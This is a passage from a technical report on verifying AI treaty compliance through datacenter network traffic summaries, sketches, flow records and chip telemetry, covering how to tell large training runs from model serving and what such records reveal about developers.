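With an eight-byte counter in every cell, the full matrix for 16,384 accelerators takes 2.1 GB. Treating each server of eight accelerators as one sender and receiver shrinks it to 34 MB, but the verifier can no longer tell which accelerators in a server were active. Listing only the pairs that exchanged data would take about 4 MB, given the 164,000 active pairs assumed in the previous section and 24 bytes per entry (two addresses, a byte count and a packet count).

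| Form of the matrix | One window | 67 days, one-minute windows | 67 days, one-second windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerator pairs | 2.1 GB | 207 TB | 12.4 PB |
| All server pairs | 34 MB | 3.2 TB | 194 TB |
| List of active pairs | 3.9 MB | 0.4 TB | 23 TB |

Only the full matrix at one-second intervals exceeds the 2.4 PB set aside for the run. The list is smaller than the full matrix when fewer than a third of the cells are active. Even the 4.2 million pairs of a mixture-of-experts model with groups of 256 fill only 1.6% of the cells and take up 100 MB as a list.

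Analyzing the matrices should not be an obstacle either. Using hundreds of GPU servers, Kepner and colleagues analyzed matrices fast enough for a network carrying 10 petabits per second, while the reference cluster can send at most 6.6. Their test used random data and measured only the time needed to analyze the matrices, not the time needed to build them. But a verifier would need far less computing power than they used, because the taps would already have reduced billions of packets to one number per pair.

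### Adding tables and sketches

Combining exact tables is simple: the verifier adds the counts for the same pair. Count-Min and Count Sketch tables can also be added, because both are linear. Yuan, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *On the (Generative) Linear Sketching Problem*, write such a sketch as

b = Φf,

where f is the list of true totals for all pairs and b is the list of counters. For Count-Min, Φ is a table of zeros and ones that records which counters each pair uses. Taps with the same hash functions have the same Φ, so adding their counters gives Φf₁ + Φf₂ = Φ(f₁ + f₂). This is exactly the sketch that a single tap would have produced from all the traffic.

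Suppose two taps each keep a Count-Min sketch with two rows and four columns. The network splits pair A's traffic, sending 20 GB past tap 1 and 30 GB past tap 2. Pair B sends 10 GB past tap 1, and pair C sends 5 GB past tap 2. In row 1, A and C share column 1, and B has column 3. In row 2, A and B share column 2, and C has column 4.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tap 1 | 20, 0, 10, 0 | 0, 30, 0, 0 |
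| Tap 2 | 35, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 0, 5 |
| Sum | 55, 0, 10, 0 | 0, 60, 0, 5 |

The combined estimate for A is 55 GB, the smaller of 55 and 60, which is 5 GB too high. The estimates for B and C are exact. If the verifier instead estimated A at each tap and added the results, it would get 20 + 30 = 50 GB, which is correct. With Count-Min, adding separate estimates is never less accurate than adding the sketches first, because it uses the smallest counter from each tap.

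Adding the sketches together saves storage, though. Storing a separate 11 MB sketch for each of the 1,024 racks takes 11 GB per window, five times the size of the full exact matrix, but their sum takes only 11 MB.

Counters from different taps can be meaningfully added only if the taps use the same hash functions. A verifier who changes the hash functions after every window therefore has to change them at all the taps at once. *A Data Streaming Algorithm for Estimating Entropies of OD Flows* (Zhao, Lall and colleagues, 2007) suggests sending every device the same random number, from which each can generate the same hash functions.

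### Packets that pass several taps

Adding the counts from all taps gives totals that are too high if several taps count the same packet. If every switch in the reference cluster counted the packets it forwarded, a 30 GB transfer would be counted as 30 GB if it stayed within a rack, 90 GB if it went between racks in one pod, and 150 GB if it went between pods. Dividing the whole matrix by one number would not correct this, because the overcount depends on the path.

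The simplest remedy, as with full recording, is to count each packet only on its way up from the rack switch. The 128 cells for traffic between a rack's two servers then stay empty, even if the servers' accelerators work together.

The verifier can also find duplicate records by comparing packet headers. Two records with the same addresses, queue pair and sequence number normally belong to the same packet. But sequence numbers can start again after 1.4 seconds, and a retransmitted packet keeps its old number. Storing an eight-byte hash of every packet for one second would take 1.6 TB at full speed. This check is therefore better suited to samples, such as those that taps choose by hash in the method described by Zseby and colleagues.

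*Sketch Disaggregation Across Time and Space* (Langlet, Ben Basat and colleagues, 2025) describes DiSketch, a system that makes use of packets passing through several switches. Each switch holds one row of a sketch, and the rows along a packet's path together act as one sketch. A central computer combines the rows by taking the minimum or median, so counting the same packet at several switches improves the estimate instead of inflating it. Switches with little memory divide each window into shorter periods and track each flow in only one of them, and the computer then scales up the result.

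In a simulation with about two million packets of internet traffic and 20 switches averaging 512 KB of memory each, DiSketch had a typical error of 0.09 packets per flow, compared with 0.8 for an earlier distributed design and 460 for ordinary sketches on the core switches. DiSketch needed about a quarter as much memory as the earlier design to get the error below one packet.

These results probably would not hold in an AI cluster. The method assumes that the computer has each flow's path, but the MRC protocol can spread one transfer over hundreds of paths. It also assumes that a flow's rate stays fairly steady within a window, but training traffic comes in short bursts, and a switch that tracks a flow for an eighth of a window could miss the burst entirely.

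### Flows that take many paths

A split flow causes no error in the matrix if the verifier has a tap on every path and adds up the counts. It can cause an error if each tap reports only its large flows. For example, a pair that sends 30 GB a minute spread evenly over 32 links puts less than 1 GB a minute on each, so no tap with a threshold of 1 GB a minute would report it. In *A Tutorial on Network Data Streaming*, Xu calls an item that is large only in total a global iceberg, and gives the example of an attack whose packets reach the victim through many entry points. The verifier should therefore add the counts from all taps before applying any threshold.

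The effect of a broken tap also depends on how the network splits traffic. If it spreads each transfer evenly over 32 links, losing one tap lowers every total from that rack by about 3%. If it keeps each connection on one link, most totals stay correct, but a pair that uses only the affected link is missing from the matrix.

### Direct counts, bitmaps and link totals

When every link out of the racks has a tap, the verifier can build the matrix by direct counting. Adding the tables from a rack's 32 links gives 16 complete rows, because no other rack contributes to them. The verifier then stacks the rows from all the racks. If each tap sends a list of its active pairs, with 160 pairs per rack, the taps together produce about 126 MB per window.

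In an AI cluster, a packet's destination address identifies its column in the traffic matrix. Internet providers have a harder task because the address does not directly show where the packet will leave their network. Xu explains that measuring their traffic directly means combining records from every entry point with routing data, and that limits on storage and processing force operators to sample.

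Zhao, Kumar, Wang and Xu published an alternative in 2005 that does not require reading the destination. Each entry and exit point keeps a bitmap, a row of b bits that all start at zero. For every packet, the device hashes the parts that stay the same along the route and sets the bit at the resulting position to one. If U bits are still zero at the end of the window, the estimated number of packets is

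b × ln(b/U).

To find how many packets went from point i to point j, the verifier needs only their two bitmaps. Combining them with a bitwise OR, which sets a bit if it is set in either, gives a bitmap of all the packets that passed i, j or both. The number that passed both is then

packets at i + packets at j − packets in the combined bitmap.

The method is accurate for large cells of the traffic matrix but inaccurate for small ones. Suppose each bitmap has a million bits, 500,000 packets enter at i, and 400,000 leave at j. If 100,000 packets are common to both, the variance formula in Xu's slides gives a standard error of about 440 packets, or 0.4%. If only 1,000 are common to both, the standard error is about 560 packets, or 56%.

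According to Xu, the bitmaps are several times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of data, but they count packets, not bytes. That matters little for training traffic, where nearly all data packets are the same length. Their size is a bigger drawback. At 10% load, a port sends 72 million packets a minute, so a bitmap with one bit per packet takes 9 MB, about 70 times the size of an exact row with a counter for every possible receiver. Sampling would shrink the bitmap but increase the error.

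One advantage of a bitmap is that it records where packets entered and left, regardless of what is in their headers. If a prover reprogrammed its switches to deliver packets somewhere other than the stated address, a matrix based on addresses would be wrong, but taps at the true destination would still record matching packets. The prover could prevent a match by altering packets on the way, though the verifier might then notice packets that left one rack and never arrived at another.

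The easiest data to obtain are the totals on each link, which switches already record. The verifier can write one equation per link, setting the sum of all transfers that use the link equal to its total. But counting both directions, the accelerator ports and the links above the rack switches give only 98,304 equations, far too few for 268 million unknown cells.

Different traffic matrices can produce the same port totals. Among four accelerators, 1 and 2 might send each other 10 GB, and so might 3 and 4. Alternatively, the four might form a ring in which each sends 10 GB to the next. Every port sends and receives 10 GB in both cases, so the port totals cannot distinguish two small jobs from one job twice the size. Statistical methods select one of the possible matrices by assuming something about typical traffic. Assuming that traffic spreads evenly gives 3.3 GB for each of the twelve sender-receiver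 pairs, which is wrong in both cases.

Recovering flows from a sketch can have the same difficulty, because a small sketch has fewer counters than there are flows. Yuan and colleagues show that some information then cannot be recovered unless the analyst knows something else about the traffic. They test two ways to improve the estimates, and both need a list of the active flows.

One method uses only the counters. It starts with the Count-Min estimates, calculates the counters they would produce, and scales each estimate by how far the real counters differ. In the two-tap example, a single round lowers the estimate for A from 55 to 50.6 GB, close to the true 50 GB. On two sets of internet traffic, ten rounds reduced Count-Min's average error by 76% to 86%.

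The other method, FLORE, trains a generative model on past counters to fill in what the sketch has lost. It reduced errors by up to a factor of 1,000 compared with earlier methods. For a treaty, refining from the counters alone is easier to defend, because a generative model fills gaps with traffic that resembles the past. A prover could reasonably object to an accusation based on such a guess. A hidden job might also look unlike anything in the training data.

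### When some links have no tap

Each packet's header contains its source and destination, so the verifier can recover much of the matrix even if some racks have no taps. Traffic from an untapped rack to a tapped one appears on the tapped rack's downward links. The monitor should count downward traffic only from untapped racks, so that it doesn't count packets between tapped racks twice. If 10% of the racks are untapped, only the cells for traffic among those racks are missing, about 1% of the matrix.

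That 1% could still hide a job on about 1,600 accelerators, and a prover who knew which racks had no taps would run the job there. If the verifier can trust the port counters in those racks, it can subtract the traffic it has already identified from their link totals. The remainder shows how much data the untapped racks exchanged among themselves, but not which accelerators took part.

Bharti, Kankar and colleagues found in *Inferring Invisible Traffic* that traffic matrices typically have low effective rank, meaning that a few repeated patterns account for most of the table. An analyst can then infer some missing cells from visible ones. All-to-all traffic within a group has roughly this structure, but ring traffic does not, because every sender has a different receiver. The eight-accelerator matrix above has full rank, so no row is a combination of the others. Such inference is a poor substitute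 for a tap when checking whether someone is hiding a training run.

### Counting partners and measuring concentration

A monitor can also produce much smaller summaries, such as the number of different partners each accelerator has. The verifier can also read this from a complete matrix, as fan-out and fan-in. *Per-Flow Cardinality Estimation Based On Virtual LogLog Sketching* (2018) treats counting the distinct destinations among all packets from one source as a standard problem in network monitoring.

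HyperLogLog is a widely used method for estimating the number of different addresses. The monitor hashes each destination address into a string of random-looking bits and counts the zeros at the start. About one address in 1,024 produces a string with at least ten leading zeros, so the longest run of leading zeros gives a rough estimate of the number of different addresses. An estimate from one run is unreliable, so the monitor divides the addresses among many small registers, keeps the longest run in each, and combines them. With 1,024 registers, the standard error is about 3% and the summary takes less than a kilobyte.

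The registers can be small because they store only the length of a run. *DATALITE* (2007), a Bell Labs design for measuring traffic across a whole network, uses similar digests, whose size grows only with log log N for N packets. *Distinct counting with a self-learning bitmap* (2011) reports that HyperLogLog's errors stayed within 8% in simulations based on traffic between internet routers.

To merge two HyperLogLog summaries, the verifier keeps the larger value in each register. The same address always produces the same run of zeros, so a partner counts once even if its packets pass five taps or take 32 paths. In the reference cluster, an exact count needs only 2 KB per accelerator, for a bitmap with one bit per possible partner. The verifier can merge these bitmaps with a bitwise OR. HyperLogLog is more useful where the set of possible addresses is very large or unknown, as on the links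 to the outside world.

Entropy measures how evenly traffic is spread. If pair i accounts for a share pᵢ of all traffic, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The matrix's entropy is zero if one pair sends all the traffic, and log₂ n bits if n pairs send equal amounts. The eight-accelerator matrix has an entropy of 3.7 bits, the same as about 13 equally busy pairs. In the reference cluster, the entropy is 17.3 bits for 163,840 equally busy pairs, and would be 28 bits if all possible pairs were equally busy.

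Zhao and colleagues point out that entropy can reveal changes that barely affect traffic volumes, such as when a link fails and its flows move elsewhere. Their method estimates both the volume and the entropy of the traffic between every entry and exit point, using only one pair of sketches at each point. Each flow has a fixed random number, which the monitor adds to its counters for every packet of that flow. When the verifier subtracts the exit point's sketch from the entry point's, the flows that passed both points cancel out, and the difference shows how much traffic the two points had in common.

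In tests with traffic from an internet provider, average errors stayed below about 11% for pairs with at least 2.5% of the traffic at the entry point, and grew as the share fell. In all-to-all traffic among 256 accelerators, each pair accounts for only 0.4% of the sender's traffic. The entropy formula is also accurate only for flows of up to a few thousand packets, so the method measures larger flows separately. A pair of accelerators that exchanges 30 GB a minute sends more than seven million packets a minute, so nearly all the traffic in a training cluster would need separate counters, and it is easier to compute the entropy from an exact matrix.

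Entropy reveals much less about the developer than a full matrix does, but it cannot show how many accelerators work together. For example, one ring of eight accelerators has the same entropy as two separate rings of four, three bits, because both arrangements have eight equally busy pairs.

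## Which summaries are enough to recognize a large training run?

To recognize a large training run, a verifier has to find out how many accelerators work together, for how long, in what rhythm, and how much data they exchange. The table shows how much of this the verifier can learn from three kinds of summary, ordered from least to most detailed.

| Summary | How many | How long | Rhythm | Volume |
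|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per link | Only an upper limit | Yes | Only with very frequent readings | One total for all jobs |
| Bytes per pair | Yes, by joining pairs into groups | Yes | Only if windows are shorter than a training step | A total for each pair |
| Timed flow records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate totals for gradients and pipeline transfers |

### Bytes per link

Byte counts are the easiest evidence to collect because switches already record them for every port. The number of busy ports gives an upper limit on the size of any job, and regular readings show how long the ports stay busy. But the counters combine the traffic of all jobs, and Konishi and colleagues could not attribute their switches' byte counts to single jobs. During one of the jobs they measured, a second job on six servers was using the same part of the network.

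Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether byte counts are still enough to tell training from serving. They connected two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported the network counters every 15 seconds. For the training runs, they used all four GPUs to further train a model with 8 billion weights and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For serving, they ran a text model with 70 billion weights, an image generator and a video generator.

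Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, although one plot shows an average closer to 1 GB/s. Serving text used about 10 KB/s, and the image generator peaked at about 700 KB/s. All three serving workloads stayed below 1 MB/s once they were running. Training that communicated far less often than usual still exceeded 1 MB/s.

The exception was loading the model's weights onto the GPUs before serving, which caused a spike well above 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest judging total traffic over a longer period or exempting rare bursts. They also point out that loading sends data in only one direction, while accelerators that sum gradients both send and receive.

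Readings taken every 15 seconds are too far apart to show the repeating traffic pattern of training. The gradient exchanges in this experiment took milliseconds, so a series of bursts at nearly full speed looked like a flat line. On the reference cluster, each reading would average over more than two of Llama 3's 6.2-second steps.

The gap between training and serving was probably wider in this experiment than in a large cluster. The training runs used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest during every step. This sends more data than ordinary data parallelism. The text model ran on a single server, so its GPUs had nothing to send to the other server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they did not test models spread over dozens of GPUs in many servers, as commercial services often do.

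### Serving a model from many servers

*OptiNIC* (2025), which describes a new design for RDMA network cards, offers some evidence of a gap between training and serving. In its tests on several servers, serving was far less communication-intensive than sharded training. But the tests used small models, and the largest mixture-of-experts models behave differently.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the numbers for a model with 671 billion weights. In each expert layer, a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers. The accelerator sends this list to nine experts at one byte per number, and the results come back at two bytes per number:

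9 × 7,000 × (1 + 2) = 189,000 bytes.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers have experts. Producing one token, which is about four bytes of text, therefore moves about 11 MB between accelerators.

DeepSeek reports 14,800 output tokens per second for each server of eight accelerators. At that rate, each accelerator sends about 20 GB/s, and almost all of this traffic crosses the fabric when the experts are spread over 18 servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an independent deployment on 12 servers reached 22,300 output tokens per second per server, which implies closer to 30 GB/s per accelerator.

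The same method gives an estimate for training this model. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs and about 63 million tokens per step. It limited each token to experts on four servers, and the backward pass repeats the exchanges of the forward pass, so each token generates up to 10 MB of traffic. Each GPU sends up to 300 GB per step. At 250 billion operations per token and 40% of the GPUs' maximum speed, a step takes about 19 seconds.

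| Workload | Sent by each accelerator |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3 (no experts) | 3.2 to 4.4 GB/s |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | Up to 16 GB/s |
| Serving DeepSeek-V3, generating answers | 20 to 30 GB/s |

The gap has reversed. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 1 MB/s sent per accelerator would flag all three workloads. With a threshold of 10 GB/s, it would flag DeepSeek's chatbot but miss the training of Llama 3.

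The gap between serving and training traffic reappears if the verifier measures only what enters and leaves a serving unit, the set of accelerators that jointly run one copy of the model. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, treats a rack of 72 GPUs as one unit. It estimates that a fully used rack receives 5 to 6 MB/s and sends 1 to 2 MB/s when it serves text, and receives up to 60 MB/s when users submit many images. If the same rack held one of many copies of a 671-billion-weight model in training, it would have to send more than 2 TB of gradient sums in every step. With 10-second steps, that is over 200 GB/s, thousands of times the rate for even the image-heavy case.

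The boundary has to enclose the right machines, though. When an operator processes prompts and generates answers on separate accelerators, the first group has to send the second a key-value cache, the intermediate results stored for each prompt token. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek put the cache at 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB for the largest Llama 3.1 model. In the LMSYS deployment, a server processed 52,300 prompt tokens per second. At 70 KB per token, it would have sent 3.7 GB/s to the servers that generated the answers, which is more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training.

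A prover who expects to serve models rather than train them could build these boundaries into the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes pods of chips with too little outside bandwidth to join a large training run, and calls this one of the most effective options if states need verification soon. This design would not help with a cluster that has a single fast fabric, where the verifier must infer from the traffic which accelerators belong together.

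### Bytes per pair

A verifier can find these groups from a traffic matrix. It starts with each accelerator in its own group and merges two groups whenever a member of one has sent data to a member of the other. In the previous section's example with eight accelerators, the gradient rings join accelerators 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, and the pipeline transfers join the two rings into a single group. Two jobs that exchange no data stay separate, however much traffic each sends internally.

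The pattern within a group also depends on how the developer divided the model. Li and colleagues trained the same 39-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs, once with four pipeline stages and once with two, and the resulting matrices looked clearly different. Pipeline transfers formed two diagonal lines, one for each direction, while gradient sums formed a separate pattern that repeated within each stage. A verifier could compare such a pattern with the layout the prover declared.

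A large group does not prove training, because an inference service can form one too. If any prompt-processing server can send its key-value cache to any answer-generating server, these transfers join the whole service into one group, which could have thousands of members. Ignoring pairs of servers with little traffic between them might not split the group, since the transfers are large.

Timing can help here, but the length of a matrix's windows limits how much timing detail it keeps. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on designing networks for AI, explains that a model's design and layout determine the order of its transfers as well as their size, because each computation needs certain data before it can start and produces data for the next. In its analysis of a model with 7 billion weights, traffic peaked only when several transfers overlapped. A matrix with one-minute windows doesn't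 show the order of the transfers or these peaks.

The verifier can shorten the windows. With one-second windows, which are short enough to show 6.2-second steps, a list of active pairs took up 23 TB over 67 days. With ten windows per second, the list would take up at most 230 TB, about a tenth of the 2.4 PB set aside for the run. The verifier could instead record when each transfer starts and ends.

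### LLMPrism and timed flow records

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such records to work out how many machines a training job uses and how the model is divided. The system runs on a commercial platform whose customers rent GPUs to train language models. Customers do not give the platform these details, which makes it hard for its engineers to find out why a job is slow.

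The switches copy parts of the packets to a separate server, which records each flow's start time, source address, destination address, size, duration, and the switches it passed through. LLMPrism processes these records in four stages.

1. **Grouping accelerators into jobs.** LLMPrism merges accelerators that exchange data, as described above. Traffic within a server never reaches the switches, so one job often appears as several groups. For example, the first GPUs of all servers may form one group and the second GPUs another. LLMPrism therefore also merges groups that use exactly the same set of servers.
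2. **Finding the steps.** For each pair of accelerators, LLMPrism measures the time between successive flows, which is much shorter within a training step than between steps. A statistical method called Bayesian online change-point detection calculates the probability that the pattern has just changed. If this probability exceeds 95%, LLMPrism marks the start of a new step.
3. **Separating data from pipeline parallelism.** Pipeline stages send each other activations of the same size again and again, while the gradients for one step usually travel in several flows of different sizes. LLMPrism counts the different flow sizes in each step. If the most common count is one, it labels the pair as pipeline parallelism, and otherwise as data parallelism.
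4. **Reconstructing the timeline.** Each step ends with the exchange of gradients, so the last gradient flow marks the end of the step. LLMPrism treats the gaps between transfers as computing time.

The third stage makes some mistakes, for example when records are missing and the remaining gradient flows happen to have the same size. LLMPrism corrects these mistakes with a simple rule. If A shares gradients with B, and B shares them with C, then all three hold copies of the same part of the model, so any traffic between A and C must also be gradients.

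Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. From one minute of records, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs, which the team confirmed with the people running them. The team tested the labels on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, whose layouts were known. The figures are the share of pairs that LLMPrism labeled correctly.

| Length of the records | Before correction | After correction |
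|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.00% | 100% |
| 3 minutes | 97.93% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 98.03% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 99.61% | 100% |

In another job on 1,024 GPUs, the researchers compared the reconstructed timeline with logs from the training software. The error was below 0.3%.

This is the strongest evidence that headers and timing are enough to recognize a training run. One minute of records was enough to find each job's size, rhythm and volume. To learn how long a job lasts, a verifier could repeat the analysis at random times instead of recording continuously. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzed the traffic of an 18-billion-weight model on 256 GPUs and found 65,870 cases of flows competing for the same links. These cases reduced to 1,488 recurring patterns, which suggests that the rhythm is hard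 to overlook.

But LLMPrism was built to help customers, who had no reason to disguise their jobs, so someone trying to fool it would find that easier than the results suggest. Its rules also rely on a plan of the building that shows which accelerators share a server. If two jobs each used half the accelerators in the same servers, the first stage would merge them into one.

The published tests also included no inference. LLMPrism treats all traffic as training traffic and only determines which kind of parallelism each pair of accelerators uses. When a pair serves a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens that go to each expert keeps changing, so the pair would send flows of many sizes. LLMPrism's rule would classify this as data parallelism, which is the sign of training that a verifier looks for.

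A treaty monitor would also need finer records than most switches produce, because the usual timers would merge the transfers from several training steps into one flow record.

### Estimating the model's size from its gradients

Once the verifier has separated the gradients from other traffic, their volume gives an estimate of the model's size. Suppose a developer trains d copies of a model with N weights and uses b bytes for each gradient. By the ring all-reduce formula, the accelerators that hold one copy together send

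V = 2 × (d − 1)/d × N × b

bytes per step. For a model with 671 billion weights and two-byte gradients, N × b is 1.34 TB. Each copy therefore sends 1.34 TB per step if there are two copies, 2.35 TB if there are eight, and 2.66 TB if there are 128.

On the reference cluster, 128 copies would occupy 128 accelerators each. Every accelerator would then send 2.66 TB ÷ 128 = 20.8 GB per step. A verifier who measured this could reverse the calculation:

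N = V × d ÷ (2 × (d − 1) × b) = 671 billion weights.

The result depends on several things that the verifier may not know.

- **Number format.** The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek accumulated gradients at four bytes each. If the developer also sends them at four bytes, the same 2.66 TB belongs to a model with 336 billion weights. With four bytes for gradients and two for the updated weights, as in Llama 3, it belongs to one with 447 billion. With one byte for everything, it would be 1.34 trillion.
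- **Number of accelerators per copy.** The taps measure 20.8 GB per accelerator. If the verifier believes that a copy occupies 64 accelerators instead of 128, the estimate is half the true size.
- **Different numbers of copies.** DeepSeek's layout had two copies of each expert but 128 copies of the other weights, so no single value of d is right for the whole model.
- **Other traffic.** In DeepSeek's training run, gradient sums came to roughly 10 GB per accelerator and step, compared with up to 300 GB for the experts. A verifier who mistook all of it for gradients would overestimate the model about thirtyfold.
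- **Compression.** Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often than once per step, and the formula then gives too small a model.

Without information from the prover, an estimate within a factor of two to four is realistic for a model without experts. If the prover has declared the format and layout, the verifier can calculate the expected volume much more precisely and check whether the traffic matches.

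### Estimating the amount of computing

Gradient volume alone does not show how much computing a run uses. Avesani and colleagues explain that accelerators usually process several batches and add up the gradients locally before exchanging them. The exchange is the same size whether a step covers one batch or sixteen.

Pipeline traffic does grow with the number of tokens. Each token passes from one stage to the next as a list of numbers, whose length is part of the model's design. In the small model with 128 million weights, the list has 768 numbers of two bytes each, so a 50 MB transfer carries about 32,800 tokens. At six operations per weight per token, processing them takes 2.5 × 10¹³ operations.

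This rule overstates the computation for mixture-of-experts models, because each token uses only some of the weights. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Counting six operations for each of its 671 billion weights would give about 4 trillion, 16 times as many.

The number of accelerators and the time they spend on a job give a more reliable limit. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H800, using 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the reference cluster could do at most

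16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 10 = 1.6 × 10²⁰

operations in a 10-second step. A step could therefore cover at most 40 million tokens if the model has 671 billion weights and no experts. Over 67 days, the limit is 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers.

Actual runs stay well below peak throughput. Lucid Computing cites 38% to 43% of peak for Llama 3, which would reduce the 67-day figure to between 3.6 and 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The main uncertainties are the number format and how efficiently the developer uses the chips, and resolving them doesn't require knowing anything about the model. If an agreement sets its limit in operations, counting accelerators and days works better than estimating the model's size.

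### False alarms

Serving a mixture-of-experts model is the most likely cause of false alarms, since it involves heavy traffic among many accelerators. Generating text also produces a regular traffic pattern, because every new token passes through all the layers, but the pattern repeats much faster than in a large training run. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 400 Gb/s ports, DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 15 milliseconds per token, while training steps take seconds. The individual transfers are also small, at a few megabytes per operation according to Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025).

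The size of the group also helps identify training. DeepSeek originally processed prompts on units of 32 GPUs and generated answers on units of 320, while it trained the model on 2,048. A threshold of 1,000 accelerators would separate these cases, as long as the verifier does not mistake serving units that exchange key-value caches for a single training job. The margin is not large, though, and serving units could grow.

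Li and colleagues found another difference between training and serving that a verifier might use. When they trained a small mixture-of-experts model, each expert layer had two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The backward exchanges repeated the forward ones, because each token's gradient has to return to the experts that processed that token. Serving has no backward pass, so its traffic lacks this repetition. A monitor would need timing accurate to about a millisecond to detect the repetition, because the exchanges of successive layers follow one another closely. The idea has not been tested on production traffic.

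Some maintenance work also resembles training. DeepSeek copies its busiest experts to additional GPUs and revises the selection about every ten minutes, which may send weights between servers in regular bursts. Scientific simulations can produce equally regular traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because its traffic looks like serving while the model generates answers. After each update, the training program sends the new weights to the accelerators that generate answers. For a 671-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, each group of accelerators running a copy of the model would receive 671 GB per update. An ordinary service loads a model only occasionally, so repeated loading at regular intervals would be a clue that reinforcement learning is under way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that limits on network traffic may not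 work for reinforcement learning, because it combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training. Whether an alarm would be false in this case depends on whether states decide to count the computing spent on generating answers toward a limit on training.

### Traffic that never reaches a tap

The more accelerators the internal links of a rack or pod connect, the more computation a prover could hide there, out of reach of the taps. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s each, 18 times the speed of a 400 Gb/s port. If its chips were as fast as those in the reference cluster, one rack would have 0.4% of the cluster's computing power, so a job confined to it would be far smaller than the runs an agreement would restrict. On the same assumption, a Google pod of 9,000 accelerators would have 55%, so a prover could hide a much larger job there.

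Racks with fast internal links can also make monitoring easier. If a serving unit fits into one rack, the traffic between its experts stays inside and no longer looks like training traffic on the network between racks. A training job that spans many racks still has to exchange gradients over links that the verifier can tap. But in very large pods, the verifier needs evidence from inside the pod, such as link counters that the prover can't alter or measurements of the chips.

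### Measurements of the chips

Several studies from 2026 try to recognize training from a chip's behavior. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs provide once per second, including power, temperature, memory use, and data sent to and from the chip. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work.

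They also tested disguised training. When a type of disguise was missing from the classifier's training data, it detected as few as 43% of the hardest cases on single GPUs. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, partly because the communication between them revealed it. The largest of these tests used eight GPUs in one server, so the results provide little evidence about clusters.

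The GPU's own readings are useful only if the prover cannot falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped an external probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. They made five-second recordings at ten million readings per second, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, because the GPU draws less power while it waits for memory.

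Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. They tested the classifier on each method after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised runs for three of the methods and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. All these measurements come from a single GPU, and a verifier would need physical access to install the probes.

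*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the case where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU. It proposes running test computations on the GPU and using their speed and memory access as signs of how busy the GPU is. This could reveal hidden activity, but detecting that a GPU is busy is less specific than recognizing training.

A power reading may show that a GPU is training something, but not whether it is working alone or with 10,000 others. A traffic matrix from the network fabric can show that. Inside a large pod, the verifier could instead measure a random sample of chips. If it measured 100 GPUs with a false-alarm rate of 3%, about three would look like they were training even if the whole pod were serving users. If a tenth of the pod were training a model, about 13 would. The verifier would still have to investigate the flagged GPUs, because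 a classifier can misjudge the same legitimate workload on every chip that runs it.

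## What do traffic summaries reveal about a developer, and how can that be limited?

The evidence that a verifier needs to recognize a large training run would also help a competitor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of accelerators, their steady use near peak speed, and the communication patterns of each form of parallelism as possible signs of frontier training. Customers who rent GPUs usually withhold their machine counts and parallelism settings from the cloud platform for privacy reasons, according to Jiang and colleagues. Their system, LLMPrism, recovered both from one minute of flow records.

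Flow records also reveal faults. LLMPrism, which is mainly meant to find them, raises an alert when a training step, a group of accelerators or a switch is unusually slow. In one case, transfers through several switches slowed to 30–60 Gb/s from the usual 100–180 Gb/s. A rival with such records could work out how often a run stops, how long the developer takes to restart it and, from the time per step, how efficiently the developer uses its chips.

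Idle time can be sensitive too. At a data center that does military or intelligence work, a sudden rise in traffic could reveal an operation.

The next table shows what each kind of summary would reveal about a large run on the reference cluster if the parties took no precautions.

| Summary | Parallel layout | Step time | Model size | Failures and idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers with timestamps | Yes | Yes | Within a factor of two to four | Yes |
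| Timed flow records | Yes | Yes | Within a factor of two to four | Yes |
| Sampled packets, 1 in 100,000 | Yes, after a minute or so | Yes, if steps last several seconds | Roughly | Yes, except very short ones |
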